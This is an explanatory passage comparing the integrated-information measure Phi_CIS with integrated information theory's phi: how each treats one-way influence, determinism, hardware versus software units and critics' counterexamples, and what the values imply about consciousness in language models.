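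Exact calculation is possible only for very small networks. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) calculates its quantities exactly for networks of four and five binary nodes, whose states update simultaneously and independently given the previous network state. It then applies the same analysis to trained recurrent networks and language models.

### Influence in one direction

Even when two researchers agree on the units, the time step and the source of randomness, they can disagree about whether a system is integrated at all. Suppose part A influences part B, B doesn't influence A, and nothing outside acts on both. $\Phi_{CIS}$ lies between the transfer entropy from A to B and stochastic interaction, which adds the transfer entropy from B to A and the dependence between the present values given the past. Both additions are zero here, so the two limits coincide and

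$$\Phi_{CIS} = I(Y_B;X_A|X_B).$$

If A is a fresh coin flip at each step and B copies it, this is 1 bit.

Integrated information theory gives the same system zero, because it can cut the unused direction alone. Cutting the connections from B to A means replacing B's state by uniform random values when calculating what A will do:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(y_A|x) = \tfrac12\sum_{x_B} p(y_A|x_A,x_B) = p(y_A|x_A).$$

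This equals the original probability, so the cut changes nothing and integrated information is zero. The same is true of every purely **feed-forward** system (one without loops) of two or more units, because at least one unit receives nothing from the others and cutting its inputs changes nothing. The theory thus requires every part both to affect the rest and to be affected by it, whereas $\Phi_{CIS}$ removes both directions at once and detects influence in either direction.

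The theory's own phi values have also changed recently. In version 4.0, a deterministic system can score highly because each state completely specifies the next. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that such a system has no alternatives available to it. They add *intrinsic differentiation*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the next state that the system specifies, and cap system phi at this value. A system that determines its next state with certainty therefore has a system phi of zero.

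| System | $\Phi_{CIS}$ | Theory, 2023 | Theory, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 is a fresh coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two units swap values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two units both take $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A single unit keeps its value three times out of four | 0 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

In the last row, $\Phi_{CIS}$ is zero because there is no second unit to influence the first. But in the theory, a single unit is indivisible, so all its intrinsic information counts as integrated. Under the theory's latest revised formula, a unit that keeps its value with probability 0.744 scores highest, at 0.427, so the unit in the table is almost ideal.

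### Hardware and software

The theory also applies to different things than $\Phi_{CIS}$ does. We can calculate $\Phi_{CIS}$ for any variables whose joint distribution we know, including the simulated neurons of a program. Albantakis and colleagues define the units of a conscious system as the things, ideally the smallest ones, that we can observe and manipulate and that have their own causes and effects. For a language model, these would be components of the chips that run it.

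An attention head is not a component of this kind, because its output is a set of numbers in memory that circuits read, combine and write elsewhere, and the same circuits serve many heads in turn. The same program can also run on chips with different wiring, and a feed-forward program can run on circuits that contain loops. We therefore cannot infer the computer's Φ from the theory's Φ for a diagram of the program. If engineers built the network with one physical component for each unit, connected as in the diagram, we would have to apply the theory to those components.

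Two systems can therefore behave identically but differ in Φ. For example, a recurrent network that runs for ten steps gives the same output for the same input as a feed-forward network with a separate copy of every unit for each step. The theory can assign the recurrent network a positive Φ, but it assigns zero to the feed-forward network as a whole. No behavioural test could confirm this difference, which troubles people who think that evidence of consciousness has to come from what a system does or reports.

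### What a value implies about consciousness

The theory's proponents hold that Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness only when it is calculated by the theory's rules for a physical system in a particular state. $\Phi_{CIS}$ and $\Phi_T$ average over states, use observed frequencies and can be applied to software, so on this view a high $\Phi_T$ in a simulated agent is no evidence of experience. Akbari and colleagues report that proponents consider present AI systems almost incapable of consciousness, however well they perform, because these systems lack the necessary causal structure.

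The theory implies that a language model has no single experience of its own, but not that a computer contains no consciousness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that the theory divides all of space and time into non-overlapping patches, each with some form of experience, which is minimal in nearly all of them. A computer would then consist of many tiny patches, unless some larger part of it had more system phi than every part or whole that overlaps with it.

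Langer and Ay use their measures only to quantify complexity. They note that a soft human hand can hold a fragile object without exact control of its pressure, while a metal robot hand requires more precise calculation and so probably more integrated information. They ask whether this would make our experience of the task less conscious than the robot's, and for this reason they leave consciousness aside and study how brain, body and environment share the work. Similarly, the results of Langer and colleagues suggest a relation between free energy and information integration, but not necessarily one between free energy and consciousness as integrated information theory defines it.

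Barrett and colleagues describe two forms of the theory that correspond roughly to these positions. The strong form identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere in nature. Under the weak form, researchers look for measures, such as the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, that correlate with consciousness in particular experiments. Even the weak form offers little support for claims about artificial agents, because the evidence for such measures comes from humans and other animals, whose state of consciousness researchers can judge in other ways, and no one has an independent way to check a measure on a language model.

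Critics object that the theory assigns large values to systems that few people would call conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed to grids of simple logic gates whose Φ grows without limit as the grid grows, even if every gate is inactive. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of binary units in which each takes the XOR of itself and its two clockwise neighbours, and proves that for suitable sizes the whole ring has more system phi than any of its parts, as the theory requires of a conscious system. When all the units are 1, the ring's Φ exceeds $2.6\times10^7$ at 20 units and $1.8\times10^{46}$ at 40.

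There are two replies to such examples. Barrett and colleagues argue that a high Φ need not mean a great deal of consciousness. An inactive grid never changes its state, so its experience would never change and, according to the theory, would be of empty space. They suggest characterizing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time, but admit that some people will still find any consciousness in a grid implausible. The other reply is that under the 2025 revision, the ring's system phi is zero because the ring is deterministic, so it no longer qualifies as conscious. However, a little randomness in each unit would make the value positive again, so this reply applies only narrowly.

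The revision also matters for computers, because engineers design digital circuits to be as deterministic as possible. A perfectly deterministic logic circuit would get zero even if it contained loops. A real chip is not perfectly deterministic, so its value may not be zero. Mayner and colleagues also allow a system to gain differentiation from quantum randomness, fluctuations in its surroundings, or the grouping of many small components into larger units.

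Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory's aims, doubt that a real chip or brain has a value of Φ. Calculating Φ requires a search through every way of dividing a physical system into units, states and time steps, using the probabilities of the next state given only the present state for each division. Under many of these divisions, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and then the formulas have no unique answer. So far, researchers have calculated the theory's Φ only for toy models.

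Measures such as $\Phi_{CIS}$ are therefore proxies for the theory's Φ, not approximations to it. An approximation has a known target and a limit on its error, while a proxy only tends to go along with something else, as a country's economic output goes along with its standard of living. The objection also applies to confident denials. If Φ is undefined for real hardware, the theory can't yet establish that a computer running a language model has a Φ of zero, or that it has a positive one.
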